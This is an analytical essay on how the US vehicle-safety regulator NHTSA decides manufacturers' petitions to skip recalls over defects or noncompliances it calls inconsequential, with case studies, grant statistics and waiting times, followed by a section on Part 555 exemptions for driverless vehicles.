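In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, the legal scholar Adler (2005) argues that regulators should use population risk, the number of deaths a hazard causes, or some other measure that takes account of how many people are exposed. He criticizes agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which often use individual risk, defined as the added probability of death for a particular person. NHTSA's test is even further from population risk than individual risk is. For a General Motors owner who did not know whether her belt was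 bad, individual risk would include the one-in-13,800 chance that it was, whereas NHTSA assumes that it is.

Ignoring how many vehicles are affected can also make a regulator too lenient. NHTSA excused about 80 percent of the General Motors vehicles. If the fault was evenly spread, these had about four times as many bad belts as the rest, but the extra head movement in a rollover was about half as large. If rollovers were equally common in both groups and injuries rose in proportion to head movement, the excused vehicles would have produced about twice as many extra rollover injuries as the rest. Injuries may well rise faster than head movement, since a little extra movement does no harm until the head hits something, and that would make NHTSA's decision easier to defend. NHTSA's test did not require it to work this out.

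American law does take numbers into account when the government alleges a defect. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a case about wheels that had broken on the company's pickup trucks, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had to prove a "significant number" of failures. The number had to be more than trivial but not necessarily a large percentage, and the failure rate was relevant. If no standard had covered seat belt locks, General Motors could have used its 0.007 percent as a serious argument.

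The better defense of this difference is that a regulator can seldom check a manufacturer's estimate of how rare a fault is, though this defense is weaker wherever an outsider can easily measure the rate. Another defense is that a standard means NHTSA has already decided what the product must do, while without one, failures may be the only evidence that anything is wrong. But NHTSA's decision that every new seat belt must lock at 0.7 g did not settle whether it was worth inspecting 261,801 vehicles to find a few dozen with faulty belts.

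## Evidence that persuades the vehicle regulator and evidence that does not

Manufacturers usually win an inconsequentiality petition by showing that the people a requirement protects are still protected by something else, or lose so little protection that nobody would notice. They often lose because their evidence doesn't address NHTSA's question. For example, a company may show that nobody has complained about a lamp when NHTSA wants to know whether the lamp causes glare in fog.

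### Correct information nearby

A wrong label does little harm if the right information is next to it, as with DaimlerChrysler's minivans. Suzuki once sold a motorcycle whose label gave its gross weight rating, the most it should weigh when loaded, as 60 pounds. Directly below, the label rated the front axle for 330 pounds and the rear axle for 540, so any rider could see that 60 was a misprint. NHTSA granted Suzuki's petition in the early 1980s. According to the Federal Register's *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect* (2020), this was the only petition the agency was known to have granted over a defect rather than a noncompliance.

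NHTSA has also granted manufacturers' petitions over letters that were too small. The table draws on NHTSA's *Collins Bus Corporation, Denial of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2022), in which the agency distinguished four such grants from a petition it denied.

| Petition | Lettering | Share of required height | What else the reader had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes, 2002 | Three letters of "Brake" on a warning light | about 78% | A second lit message and a sound | Grant |
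| Kia, 2004 | Brake and anti-lock brake warning lights | as little as 53.1% | A standard symbol and color | Grant |
| Hyundai, 2004 | Brake and anti-lock brake warning lights | as little as 78.1% | A standard symbol and color | Grant |
| General Motors, 2016 | "PARK" on the parking brake light | 76.3% | A second message, "Park Brake Set" | Grant |
| Collins, 2022 | How to open an emergency window | 80% | "EMERGENCY EXIT" in full-size letters | Denial |

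Collins had built 11,079 school buses with window instructions in letters 8 mm high, where the standard required 10 mm. NHTSA ruled against it even though its letters were closer to the required height than those in the other cases. NHTSA noted that the other letters were on dashboard lights, which drivers read. The bus label does not light up, and the people who need it may be panicking children in a bus full of smoke. A child who read only the full-size words "EMERGENCY EXIT" would not know to lift the handle and push the window.

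These are good reasons to take the label seriously, but they don't show that 2 mm makes it harder to read. Neither Collins nor NHTSA offered evidence on whether the letters were readable. Collins could have tested this inexpensively by asking some children to read both sizes in poor light. Without such a test, the burden of persuasion decided the matter.

### A second system that does the same job

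Sometimes other equipment on the vehicle makes up for the fault. New Flyer built transit buses with one emergency exit on the right side instead of two. As NHTSA recounted in the Collins decision, it excused New Flyer in 1998 because the buses had an additional roof exit, which would help in a rollover, and more than three times the required exit area.

In 2005 NHTSA excused IC Corporation, which had put two emergency doors directly opposite each other on its school buses. IC argued that the rule against this layout was about the strength of the bus body, and it promised a 15-year warranty against structural failures around the doors. Under the warranty, IC would have to pay for some of the consequences if it was wrong, but the warranty would not protect anyone if the body gave way in a crash.

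A substitute warning that gives a different message is much less persuasive. NHTSA (2022) denied a petition from Mobility Ventures covering 977 vehicles with a programming mistake in their electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control of the vehicle's direction. When the system failed, the "Traction Control Off" lamp could come on instead of the stability control warning. Mobility argued that the lamp would still alert drivers to a possible fault. But the same lamp comes on when a driver switches traction control off, and Mobility estimated that the vehicle would take about eight minutes of driving to register the stability fault. NHTSA thought the substitute lamp lacked the urgency of the correct one.

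Daimler Trucks had a similar problem with 14,340 trucks whose brake lights came on when traction control was active. It argued that the lights would warn the driver behind about ice. NHTSA replied in *Daimler Trucks North America, Denial of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2020) that a truck in this situation is usually trying to speed up or hold its speed, so the brake lights give a false signal.

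Daimler had cited the 2001 grant to General Motors over a brake light that flashed when the driver pressed the hazard button. NHTSA said that case was different because hazard lights already alert other drivers, and a brief flash from one brake light does not contradict them. This seems right, because a driver who brakes for a truck that isn't slowing down could be hit from behind, especially on ice.

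### Differences too small to notice

Lighting companies often cite a 1994 Department of Transportation study by Huey, Dekker and Lyons for the claim that most drivers cannot reliably tell two signal lamps apart if their brightness differs by less than 25 percent. NHTSA used to accept 25 percent as a rough limit for harmless deviations, but has recently refused to apply that limit to several kinds of lighting.

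NHTSA (2022) denied a petition covering 188,400 Subaru Imprezas with two lighting faults. The first was in the side reflectors, which help drivers see a stopped car at night. All four tested were too weak, by as much as 27.7 percent at one test point. Subaru said its own side-by-side test showed no noticeable difference between these reflectors and compliant ones, but NHTSA saw a clear difference in the results. The test also used a camera instead of human observers and placed the approaching car in only one position, directly in front of the reflector.

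NHTSA also objected that the 1994 study covered signal lamps, whose output is measured in different units from that of reflectors. The difference in units is not a strong objection, because under the same headlamps a reflector that is 25 percent too weak sends back 25 percent less light. A more serious limitation is that the study concerned whether drivers notice a difference in brightness. A driver approaching a stalled car has nothing to compare its reflector with and needs to see it in time to stop.

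Subaru's other fault was that its low beams exceeded glare limits by 4.7 to 19.4 percent at some test points. For this fault it had a more relevant study, a 1997 test of low-beam headlamps by Sayer, Flannagan and colleagues. Subaru said the study had found the 25 percent limit appropriate for glare. NHTSA answered that it had no study showing this much glare was safe, and that Subaru had supplied no other data. This answer does not explain what was wrong with the 1997 study, but NHTSA could leave that question open because Subaru carried the burden of proof.

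The retailer Harbor Freight made the 25 percent argument about its trailer lights in a petition that NHTSA denied in June 2026. Two of six submersible lamps were about 10 and 4 percent below the 520-candela minimum for a group of test points. NHTSA replied that the standard already allows for small variations, since a single point can be up to 40 percent too dim if the group as a whole passes. Allowing another 25 percent would duplicate that allowance.

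Another lamp, a magnetic one, was too bright. It first measured 579.81 candela, 38 percent over the maximum of 420, then fell to 520.48, or 24 percent over, once its output stabilized. Harbor Freight said all its lamps were within 25 percent of the limit, which is true of this one only if the later reading counts. NHTSA used the first reading, which was probably fair because brake lights and turn signals often come on for only a few seconds.

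Both companies also argued that their failures were random. The lighting standard requires lamps to be "designed to conform", and NHTSA accepts that an occasional lamp from a sound design may fail. But Subaru told NHTSA that damaged and worn molds were to blame, and its lamps failed at around the same test points by similar amounts. Harbor Freight had not investigated the cause of its failures, so it had no basis for calling them random.

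NHTSA will still excuse a very small shortfall. In 2020 it granted a Toyota petition about reflectors that were 0.05 percent too weak at one test point, relying mostly on a theoretical worst-case analysis.

### Tesla's headlamps

Tesla's petition covered 19,917 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2017 to 2023. Its supplier, Marelli Automotive Lighting, tested a sample of 25 lamps per side. The right-hand lamps reached between 136.2 and 230.1 candela, all above the 125-candela limit, and the left-hand lamps reached between 117.5 and 160.3.

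Tesla first argued that the extra light went upward and to the side, away from the road, so it would not be in anyone's normal line of sight. It supplied drawings and a simulation of the driver's view. In May 2024, about a month after filing the petition, it added a track test of one Model 3 and one Model Y. The test procedure came from NHTSA's rules for adaptive driving beams, headlamps that adjust to avoid dazzling other drivers. Tesla ran the first scenario, with a vehicle coming the other way at 60 mph, and found that the light stayed below the permitted maximum.

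Tesla also said it knew of no complaints, crashes or injuries. It distinguished its lamps from those in a General Motors petition that NHTSA had denied in 2022. The General Motors lamps reached 450 to 470 candela in the same zone, about twice as much as Tesla's brightest lamp.

NHTSA rejected all of this, mainly because the limit also guards against veiling glare, which is stray light that reduces contrast in a driver's view. Rain, snow and fog can scatter upward light back toward the driver or other people nearby, even if that light would miss everyone's eyes in clear air. Tesla's drawings did not address this scattering, and Tesla ran its track test under a clear sky on a dry road.

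A public commenter had made much the same argument, and NHTSA said it agreed with the commenter's points. The commenter noted that the adaptive beam procedure has eight scenarios and that Tesla had run only one, on a straight road. Curves might have produced worse results. Running the other seven would still not have been enough, because the procedure measures direct glare and its light detectors are not placed to measure veiling glare. Tesla had relied on the part of the rules that its lamps could meet, but NHTSA added that adaptive headlamps must also pass laboratory tests, which Tesla's lamps failed.

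The commenter also objected to Tesla's claim that the lamps reached 230.1 candela "at most". That was the brightest of 25 right-hand lamps, and there were nearly 20,000 on the road. Suppose Marelli chose its lamps at random. The chance that none of the 25 came from the brightest 5 percent of all right-hand lamps is:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

So the sample had a 28 percent chance of missing all of the brightest 5 percent of lamps, or about 1,000 lamps, and a 78 percent chance of missing all of the brightest 1 percent. Marelli would have needed 59 lamps per side for a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the brightest 5 percent.

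There is another way to see the problem. If 26 lamps are drawn at random, each is equally likely to be the brightest, so any untested lamp has a 1-in-26 chance of being brighter than all 25 in the sample. On that basis, about 770 of Tesla's cars would have a right-hand lamp above 230.1 candela. Tesla's petition even contained an example of this on the other side. A separate laboratory had measured one left-hand lamp at 171.27 candela, which was brighter than all 25 of Marelli's left-hand lamps. (The two laboratories might have measured slightly differently.)

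The sampling problem weakened Tesla's argument that its lamps were much dimmer than General Motors'. It probably did not decide the case, since NHTSA said the petition lacked evidence about veiling glare "regardless" of how far the lamps exceeded the limit. The commenter suggested reporting the mean and standard deviation, which would have let NHTSA estimate how bright the worst lamps were.

NHTSA had no measurements of veiling glare either. The extra light may well be trivial in fog, where the rest of the beam scatters too. Tesla could have tried to show this by putting its brightest lamps and compliant ones in artificial fog and asking people what they could see. That experiment would have addressed the purpose of the limit, but as far as the decision shows, nobody ran it.

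### Tests that found no failure

General Motors supplied far more evidence than Tesla when it asked to be excused from recalling about 5.9 million pickups and SUVs with Takata air bags. The propellant in Takata's inflators, which fill the air bags, breaks down after years of heat and humidity. An inflator can then burst and spray metal into the car. By November 2020 these ruptures had killed 18 people in the United States.

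Because the fault was a defect, General Motors had to show that an unreasonable risk could be ignored, and NHTSA demanded "extraordinarily robust and persuasive evidence". General Motors argued that its inflators would not rupture because they had thinner propellant wafers and larger vents than many other inflators, and because its vehicles stayed cooler inside. Takata had fired more than 4,200 inflators taken from these vehicles without a rupture. An aging study meant to simulate 35 years of use also produced none.

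The decision in the Federal Register shows why this was not enough. Four of the inflators had produced abnormally high pressures, and one came close to rupturing. A nearly identical inflator in another company's vehicles had ruptured once in 6,771 tests. If General Motors' inflators ruptured at the same rate, the chance of seeing no ruptures in 4,200 tests would be:

(1 − 1/6,771)⁴²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54

A clean result was therefore more likely than not even if the inflators were as dangerous as the other company's. NHTSA made a similar point about a computer model that simulated 32,000 deployments. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, the model would probably show no ruptures.

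NHTSA also objected, less convincingly, that the tests covered only 0.07 percent of the vehicles. In a large fleet, the precision of an estimate depends on how many inflators are tested and hardly at all on what share of the fleet they make up. If the sample was random, 4,200 tests without a rupture imply with 95 percent confidence that the rupture rate was below about 1 in 1,400, whether the fleet had one million vehicles or six million. But a rate near 1 in 1,400 would still be frightening for an air bag that can kill someone.

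General Motors' best evidence may have been its estimate that these air bags had deployed in 66,894 crashes without a reported rupture. At a rupture rate of 1 in 6,771, there should have been about ten ruptures. NHTSA replied that the estimate included air bags that were new when they deployed, and that ruptures might go unreported, particularly when nobody was in the passenger seat. Because the propellant degrades with age, even perfect records of past crashes could not have shown that the inflators would be safe ten years later.

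The aging study was supposed to fill that gap, but NHTSA found that it did not reproduce the pores and cracks seen in propellant from old vehicles. The computer model depended on the study, and the company's risk estimates depended on both, so thousands of pages of analysis rested partly on that one experiment.

Some manufacturers argue instead that the official test was misleading. In NHTSA's *Daimler Trucks North America, LLC, Denial of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential* (2022), the company had failed a test of the padded barrier in front of the first row of seats in 7,601 school buses. Daimler had added about 5/8 inch of foam to each side of the barrier for appearance. The test uses a metal bar whose length depends on the barrier's width, so the wider barrier required a longer bar. Daimler said the longer bar had hit the trim on the bus door, which made the barrier seem too stiff,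 and that this would not happen in a real crash.

NHTSA did not believe the bar had touched the trim, because the bar would first have had to fully compress 3.5 inches of foam and was mounted to rotate away from the door. Daimler had not explained how the contact was possible, and it had no evidence that it had tested the new design with the door trim in place before selling it. A company can have a good argument that a test gave a false result, but it still needs to show what the product does once the supposed error is removed.

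Mercedes supplied no test data for its main claim about 12 sports cars. The lid of a storage compartment between the front seats could open in a severe frontal crash, because the supplier had tested the latch at 24 times the acceleration of gravity instead of the required 30. Mercedes said the lid would slide forward, away from the occupants, and close again within about 250 milliseconds. NHTSA observed that its frontal crash tests last 150 milliseconds or less. By the company's figures, then, the lid could be open for most of the crash. Mercedes thought that was safe because the lid could not hit anyone, but NHTSA was also concerned about hard surfaces that an open lid would expose.

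### No complaints and few vehicles

Mercedes also argued that it knew of no complaints or injuries. NHTSA gives this argument almost no weight because, as the Harbor Freight case shows, a driver dazzled by a trailer light at night is unlikely to find out who made it, and even less likely to report it to the manufacturer or the government.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous lamp has a 10 percent chance of attracting at least one complaint and a harmless lamp has a 1 percent chance. The chance of no complaints is then 90 percent for the dangerous lamp and 99 percent for the harmless one, so a lack of complaints is only about 1.1 times as likely if the lamp is harmless. But a complaint is ten times as likely if the lamp is dangerous. NHTSA can therefore reasonably ignore a lack of complaints and still take complaints seriously.

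NHTSA did this in the Tesla case, but the complaint was weak evidence. A commenter wrote that Tesla's low beams left lingering spots in their vision, and NHTSA counted this as a customer complaint about what it believed were the affected cars. But the comment described glare in general and did not connect it to light above the 10-degree line. NHTSA also agreed with the other commenter that real-world glare has too many causes for anyone to attribute it to a particular fault. If that is a reason to disregard a lack of complaints, it is also a reason to treat this complaint with caution.

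The small number of cars did not help Mercedes either, because of NHTSA's rule about rarity. The argument is also weak in practice because recalling 12 cars is cheap.

### Earlier grants and consistency

Petitioners often cite earlier grants, and NHTSA routinely answers that each case depends on its facts and that earlier decisions do not bind it. In the Collins case, NHTSA reviewed six grants and found differences in all of them. Some of the differences matter, such as whether a warning lights up, but others hardly do. For example, NHTSA noted that four of the grants involved a different safety standard, which has no bearing on whether people can read small letters.

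Sometimes NHTSA changes its mind. In 1991 it excused Subaru for weak reflectors, reasoning from a study of tail lamps. When Subaru cited that grant three decades later, NHTSA said its thinking had "evolved". In the Harbor Freight case, it abandoned the reasoning of a 1996 grant to General Motors, which had allowed bright zones of a lamp to make up for a dim one. An agency should be able to correct its mistakes, and in both cases NHTSA explained what it now thought was wrong. But a company that had relied on either grant would have had no warning of the change.

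NHTSA seems more willing to follow its past denials than its past grants. In the Tesla decision it said that earlier rulings were not binding, but then relied on the similarity between Tesla's petition and the General Motors headlamp petition it had denied in 2022. This may be fair, because both cases involved the same zone and lacked the same evidence about veiling glare. Still, a petitioner should probably give more weight to an old denial than to an old grant.

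The decisions are least consistent about rarity. Despite its usual rule, NHTSA in 2018 excused General Motors over parking lamps that could go out in the daytime, partly because the fault had a "low probability of occurrence". It occurred only if the driver flicked the headlamp switch fast enough to cause at least three electrical spikes within 0.625 seconds. Perhaps NHTSA meant to distinguish a fault that seldom appears in any vehicle, and so exposes each owner to little risk, from one that is always present in a few vehicles and exposes their owners to a lot. The distinction would be sensible, but NHTSA did not draw it when it discussed the grant in 2020.

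In the Takata case, by contrast, NHTSA criticized General Motors for ignoring the risk across the whole fleet. It said that a small risk per air bag adds up over millions of vehicles. This is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that numbers don't matter. If a large fleet can make a small risk more serious, a small fleet should make it less serious. General Motors had estimated that the lifetime risk of a rupture with someone in the passenger seat was at most 1 in 3.4 million for the worse of its two inflator types. Across 5.9 million vehicles, that comes to fewer than two ruptures. NHTSA had good reasons to distrust the estimate, and it could have denied the petition on those grounds alone.

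Companies also cannot tell from the decisions how small a deviation must be to be excused. NHTSA excused reflectors that were 0.05 percent too weak and refused to excuse trailer lights when the better of two failing samples was 4 percent too dim. These figures come from different requirements, so they are only a rough guide. A lighting company with a 2 percent shortfall would do better to test what drivers can see in the conditions the requirement was written for than to look for an earlier grant that excused a larger shortfall.

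## How often harmlessness claims succeed

NHTSA does not seem to publish a grant rate for inconsequentiality petitions. It told the White House budget office in 2018 that it would not publish results from the petitions it collects. But it announces its decisions in the Federal Register, so anyone can count them. In a sample of 23 decision notices from 2020 and 2021, manufacturers won 12 and lost 11.

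### Counting the decisions

The sample comes from yearly lists of NHTSA notices on the legal website Justia, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration 2020* (2020) and *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration 2021* (2021). A notice counts as one decision if its title announces the grant or denial of an inconsequentiality petition. Other petitions, such as those from drivers who want NHTSA to investigate a defect, don't count.

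The lists contain nine grants and three denials for 2020, and three grants and eight denials for 2021. They may be incomplete, since neither includes NHTSA's *Mazda North American Operations; Denial of Petition for Inconsequentiality*, which the agency posted on its website. The figures are therefore a sample and don't support a grant rate for either year. Even if the 23 notices were a random sample, the true share of grants could be anywhere from about 33 to 70 percent.

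The totals also depend on the counting rule. One of the grants covered two petitions, from Chrysler's parent company and a glass supplier, and the General Motors air bag denial covered four. Counting petitions instead of notices gives 13 grants and 14 denials. NHTSA issued three of the denials to Ride the Ducks on the same day, over the same amphibious tour vehicles. Counting notices but treating those three as one gives 12 grants and nine denials. No title in the sample indicates a split or moot decision, but a search for "grant" and "denial" can miss split decisions, such as NHTSA's 2004 seat belt decision, which the agency called a "ruling".

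The table sorts the 23 notices by the subject of the standard.

| Subject | Grants | Denials |
|---|---|---|
| Tire and load information, and rims | 3 | 0 |
| Tires | 3 | 1 |
| Lamps and reflectors | 3 | 2 |
| Controls and displays | 1 | 0 |
| Window glass | 1 | 0 |
| Occupant crash protection | 1 | 0 |
| Seat belts and child seats | 0 | 2 |
| Bus emergency exits | 0 | 1 |
| Defrosters, wipers, hood latches and flammability | 0 | 3 |
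| Air bag defects | 0 | 2 |

The first row is the closest to pure labelling, because that standard mostly covers information such as the recommended tire pressure. Manufacturers won all three of those petitions, and three more under the same standard in Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration 2019* (2019). They lost all five petitions about seat belts, child seats, bus exits and air bag defects. These results fit NHTSA's statement that performance requirements are harder to excuse.

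However, the standard is only a rough guide to the kind of breach. Most standards mix labelling and performance requirements, and the official summaries often don't say which kind of requirement the manufacturer broke. For example, Collins lost its petition over small lettering, but the case would look like a performance case in a table like this one because it fell under the bus exit standard.

### Why the two years differ

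The order in which NHTSA worked through its backlog could explain much of its apparent sharp increase in strictness in 2021. The new administration that took office that January may also have had some effect.

Six of the nine grants in 2020 came out on a single day, as Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration July 1, 2020* (2020) and the yearly list show. At least four of those six grants were for petitions from 2019. In 2021, at least five of the eight denials were for petitions from 2016 or 2017.

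NHTSA may decide easy petitions sooner. According to the lists, it granted all eight of the noncompliance petitions from 2019 that it had decided by the end of 2021, while six of its seven decisions on petitions from 2016 and 2017 were denials. The 2019 group looks successful partly because its harder cases were still undecided. One of them was Subaru's petition about headlamps and reflectors, and Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration 2022* (2022) records its denial. A fair grant rate would include every petition from a given year, and deciding them all can take NHTSA more than five years.

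### Petitions and recalls

NHTSA estimates that manufacturers file about 30 petitions a year. It used 40 until 2011, when NHTSA lowered the figure on the basis of the previous ten years. The lists for 2020 and 2021 agree with the lower estimate, since they contain 60 notices announcing that NHTSA had received a petition, or 30 a year. (Some of these notices cover more than one petition.)

NHTSA estimates that 240 manufacturers file a total of 976 defect and noncompliance reports a year (Federal Register, 2025). Comparing this with the 30 harmlessness claims a year suggests that manufacturers claim harmlessness in about 3 percent of cases. If NHTSA grants about half of these claims, it excuses manufacturers in about 1.5 percent of cases.

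These percentages are rough, mainly because the 976 reports include defects, and manufacturers rarely petition over defects and almost never win. Noncompliance reports alone would be a better denominator. If a quarter of the reports concerned noncompliances (an invented share), manufacturers would have claimed harmlessness in about 12 percent of the cases where they had a realistic chance of success.

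The two estimates also describe different periods, and a single fault can produce several reports and petitions. In 2021, for instance, a wheelchair lift maker and the bus companies that installed its lifts all petitioned over the same faults.

Still, it is surprising that manufacturers don't file more often. If a recall costs $5 million, a petition with a 1 percent chance of success is worth $50,000 to the manufacturer, before counting the benefit of delay. Even if NHTSA's $150 estimate of the cost of a petition is much too low, something else is probably deterring manufacturers. They may worry about bad publicity, lawsuits, unsold stock or their reputation with the regulator. Many probably accept that their fault is dangerous.

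### What a grant rate cannot show

Because manufacturers choose which claims to file, a high grant rate could mean that NHTSA is lenient or that petitioners are careful. Suppose manufacturers discover 100 noncompliances, 20 of them harmless. If they petition only for those 20 and a strict regulator grants 15, the grant rate is 75 percent. If they petition for all 100 and a lenient regulator grants 75, the rate is also 75 percent, but the regulator has excused at least 55 harmful noncompliances.

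To tell these situations apart, someone would have to examine the faults themselves, including those that led to a recall without a petition. A regulator could also check whether the vehicles excused by each grant later had more crashes or injuries than compliant ones, although for a rare fault the numbers would usually be too small to show a difference.

Counts of grants and denials also leave out withdrawn petitions. A company that expects to lose can withdraw its petition and recall the vehicles, so its failed claim is never counted. If many companies did this, the share of claims that succeed would be lower than the share of decisions that are grants.

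The grant rate can also change because companies respond to the regulator's decisions. If NHTSA announced that it would no longer excuse dim reflectors, companies would probably stop petitioning over them. The grant rate might then rise even though NHTSA had become stricter, because the remaining petitions would be stronger.

### How long manufacturers wait

The lists give both the filing date and the decision date for 17 of the 23 decisions, and none of the 17 came within the 120 days that NHTSA describes as usual. The waits ranged from 149 days, for a denial to the child-seat maker Combi, to 64 months, for a denial to the bus maker Forest River. The median was about 28 months, close to the 27 months that Tesla waited for its headlamp decision. Harbor Freight petitioned over its trailer lights in November 2020 and waited about five and a half years.

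Denials took much longer than grants. The median was about 15 months for the eight grants and 54 months for the nine denials, or 39 months if the three Ride the Ducks denials count as one. The sample is small and harder cases need more work, but the owners who turned out to need a repair generally waited longest to hear about it.

The main cause seems to be a backlog. Over the two years, NHTSA announced receiving 60 petitions and published 23 decisions, 37 fewer. At that pace, it would need more than three years to decide another 37 petitions, even if nobody filed a new one. The pandemic may have slowed the agency, and companies may have withdrawn some of the petitions.

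Delays start before anyone can comment. NHTSA took nine months to publish notice that it had received Harbor Freight's petition. FR Tracker's *Docket No. NHTSA-2021-0080*, an index of Federal Register documents, lists a December 2024 receipt notice for a Chrysler petition under a docket number from 2021.

The amount of work these petitions require may not be what causes the queue. In its 2018 statement, NHTSA wrote that, for the offices that handle them, inconsequentiality petitions "do not involve much of their time". That can't be true of the General Motors air bag case, with its thousands of pages of analysis, but it is plausible for a misprinted tire label. If so, a small increase in staff time could shorten the queue considerably.

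A legal deadline might not be enough. NHTSA already has a 120-day deadline for petitions from drivers who ask it to investigate a defect, but an Associated Press review in Claims Journal (2014) found that the agency had missed it on 12 of 15 such petitions. A deadline would probably work better if missing it had a consequence, such as requiring the manufacturer to begin the recall.

### What delay costs owners

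Tesla's 19,917 cars spent about 45,000 car-years on the road while its petition was pending. That figure overstates the harm if the extra light rarely matters, but a recall can't undo any harm already done.

Owners also scrap some vehicles before the recall begins. If they scrap 5 percent of the remaining vehicles each year (an invented rate), about a quarter will be gone after five and a half years. The manufacturer never has to repair those vehicles, so a long wait makes the recall cheaper even if the company loses. Other vehicles are sold, which makes their current owners harder to find.

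As with Daimler's buses, the 15-year limit may have left some owners without a free repair. Ride the Ducks petitioned in April 2017 over vehicles from model years 1996 to 2014, and NHTSA denied the petitions in October 2021. A vehicle first sold in 2004 was about 13 years old when the company petitioned and 17 when NHTSA ruled.

Delay harms a manufacturer much less when its harmlessness claim succeeds. The manufacturer faces uncertainty and has to correct any unsold vehicles, but it would have had to correct those anyway. Owners therefore have the most to lose from a slow decision.

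### Waivers at other agencies

Many US agencies can excuse companies from rules. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) estimates how common such relief is, using a computer analysis of the U.S. Code, the Code of Federal Regulations and the Federal Register to count words that impose obligations and words that lift them, such as those about waivers and exemptions. It found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one.

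The study shows that relief from rules is a normal part of American regulation. It doesn't show how often companies ask for relief or get it, because a single exemption clause may produce thousands of waivers or none. It also argues that decisions that lift obligations get much less attention in administrative law than decisions that impose them. NHTSA's procedure is better than that pattern suggests, since the agency invites comments and publishes its reasons. It still lacks a running count of petitions, outcomes and waiting times, which would take little work to keep.

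The law professor Aaron Nielson wrote a 2017 report on how federal agencies use waivers, exemptions and decisions not to enforce rules. He wrote it for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference then recommended that agencies explain their waivers in writing, treat similar parties alike, and consider revising a rule if they keep approving similar waivers of it.

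NHTSA granted all six petitions under the tire information standard that appear in the lists from 2019 to 2021, and eight of the 60 receipt notices from 2020 and 2021 concerned the same standard. The standard may need revising, but harmless misprints don't prove that the rule is wrong. A label with the wrong tire pressure can be dangerous, and a manufacturer that knew NHTSA would overlook small mistakes might check its labels less carefully. NHTSA could instead keep the rule and decide the simplest labelling petitions by a faster procedure, leaving more time for the petitions about seat belts and bus exits.

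## Exemptions sought before a vehicle is sold

A manufacturer that wants to build vehicles that break a standard can ask NHTSA for permission in advance under Part 555 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An inconsequentiality petition under Part 556, by contrast, concerns a mistake the company has already made. Part 555 has become important to developers of driverless vehicles because many standards are written for vehicles with a human driver, so a car with no brake pedal, mirrors or wipers breaks several at once. In July 2026 NHTSA used the procedure to let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, charge for rides in such a car.

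### The four grounds

An applicant needs at least one of the four grounds in section 30113 of the U.S. Code. The table is based on NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, which the agency issued with the Zoox decision.

| Ground | What the company must show | Limit on numbers | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Complying would cause substantial hardship, and it tried in good faith to comply | Only for companies making fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year | 3 years |
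| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard requires | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Overall safety | Complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as compliant ones | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

Two of the grounds require at least as much safety as compliance would provide, but they measure it differently. A new safety feature must protect people at least as well as the specific standard it departs from. Under the overall-safety ground, a company can offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another, such as poorer visibility with better brakes. It must submit any test results showing how far the vehicle falls short of the standard, and any showing that the vehicle is safer overall than it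 would be if it complied.

Unlike the other grounds, the hardship ground lets a small manufacturer sell a less safe car when a compliant one would cost too much. The company has to itemize the cost of complying and disclose its accounts for the past three years. A manufacturer can't argue hardship in an inconsequentiality petition, where NHTSA considers only safety.

Whatever the ground for an exemption, NHTSA must also find that it is consistent with the public interest and with the aims of the vehicle safety law. The agency reads "public interest" to include innovation, jobs and access for disabled people. Under section 30113, NHTSA "may" grant an exemption, whereas under the recall provisions it "shall" grant one. NHTSA can therefore refuse a Part 555 exemption even to a company that proves its vehicle is safe.

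Under the interim guidance, a company can meet the overall-safety ground's requirement that compliance would prevent the sale by stating that it would, listing the ways its vehicle fails to conform and justifying its claim of equal safety. The application therefore depends almost entirely on the safety comparison. The requirement itself looks more demanding, since a company could usually add a brake pedal without making its car more dangerous. NHTSA also warned in older guidance that exemptions do not excuse a company merely because a standard conflicts with its preferred design.

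### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro applied in October 2018 for an exemption to build the R2X, an electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph and no room for people. The company asked to leave out the mirrors and the approved windshield, and to keep the backup camera running when the vehicle was not in reverse. NHTSA granted the exemption for up to 5,000 vehicles in February 2020, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Grants Low-Speed Driverless Delivery Vehicle Safety Exemption* (2020).

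In *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), NHTSA judged the R2X's safety by comparing it with a compliant version of the same vehicle, which would also have had no driver or passengers. This comparison strongly favored Nuro. Mirrors help a human driver see, but the R2X used cameras and sensors. The windshield standard protects occupants, and the R2X carried none. NHTSA added that protruding mirrors might hit someone.

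NHTSA did not compare how safely the R2X's software drove with how safely a person drives, because refusing the exemption would not have kept the software off the road. No federal standard covers the driving ability of an automated system, and low-speed vehicles do not need human controls, so Nuro could lawfully have run the same software in a vehicle with mirrors and a windshield. This reasoning is sound, but the public could easily have taken "at least as safe as a compliant vehicle" to cover the software's driving, which it did not. NHTSA partly made up for this by requiring Nuro to report on how the vehicles operated for as long as they were in use.

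### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors had applied for an exemption in January 2018, before Nuro did, for a version of its Bolt electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. This was a harder case because the car would carry passengers at ordinary road speeds. NHTSA took more than a year to invite public comments, and General Motors withdrew the petition in 2020 before NHTSA had made a decision.

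In 2022 the company and its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, petitioned again, this time for the Origin, a shuttle with facing seats and no human controls. In October 2023, while NHTSA was considering the petition, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with conventional controls, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped work on the Origin in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and cost, and withdrew that petition too.

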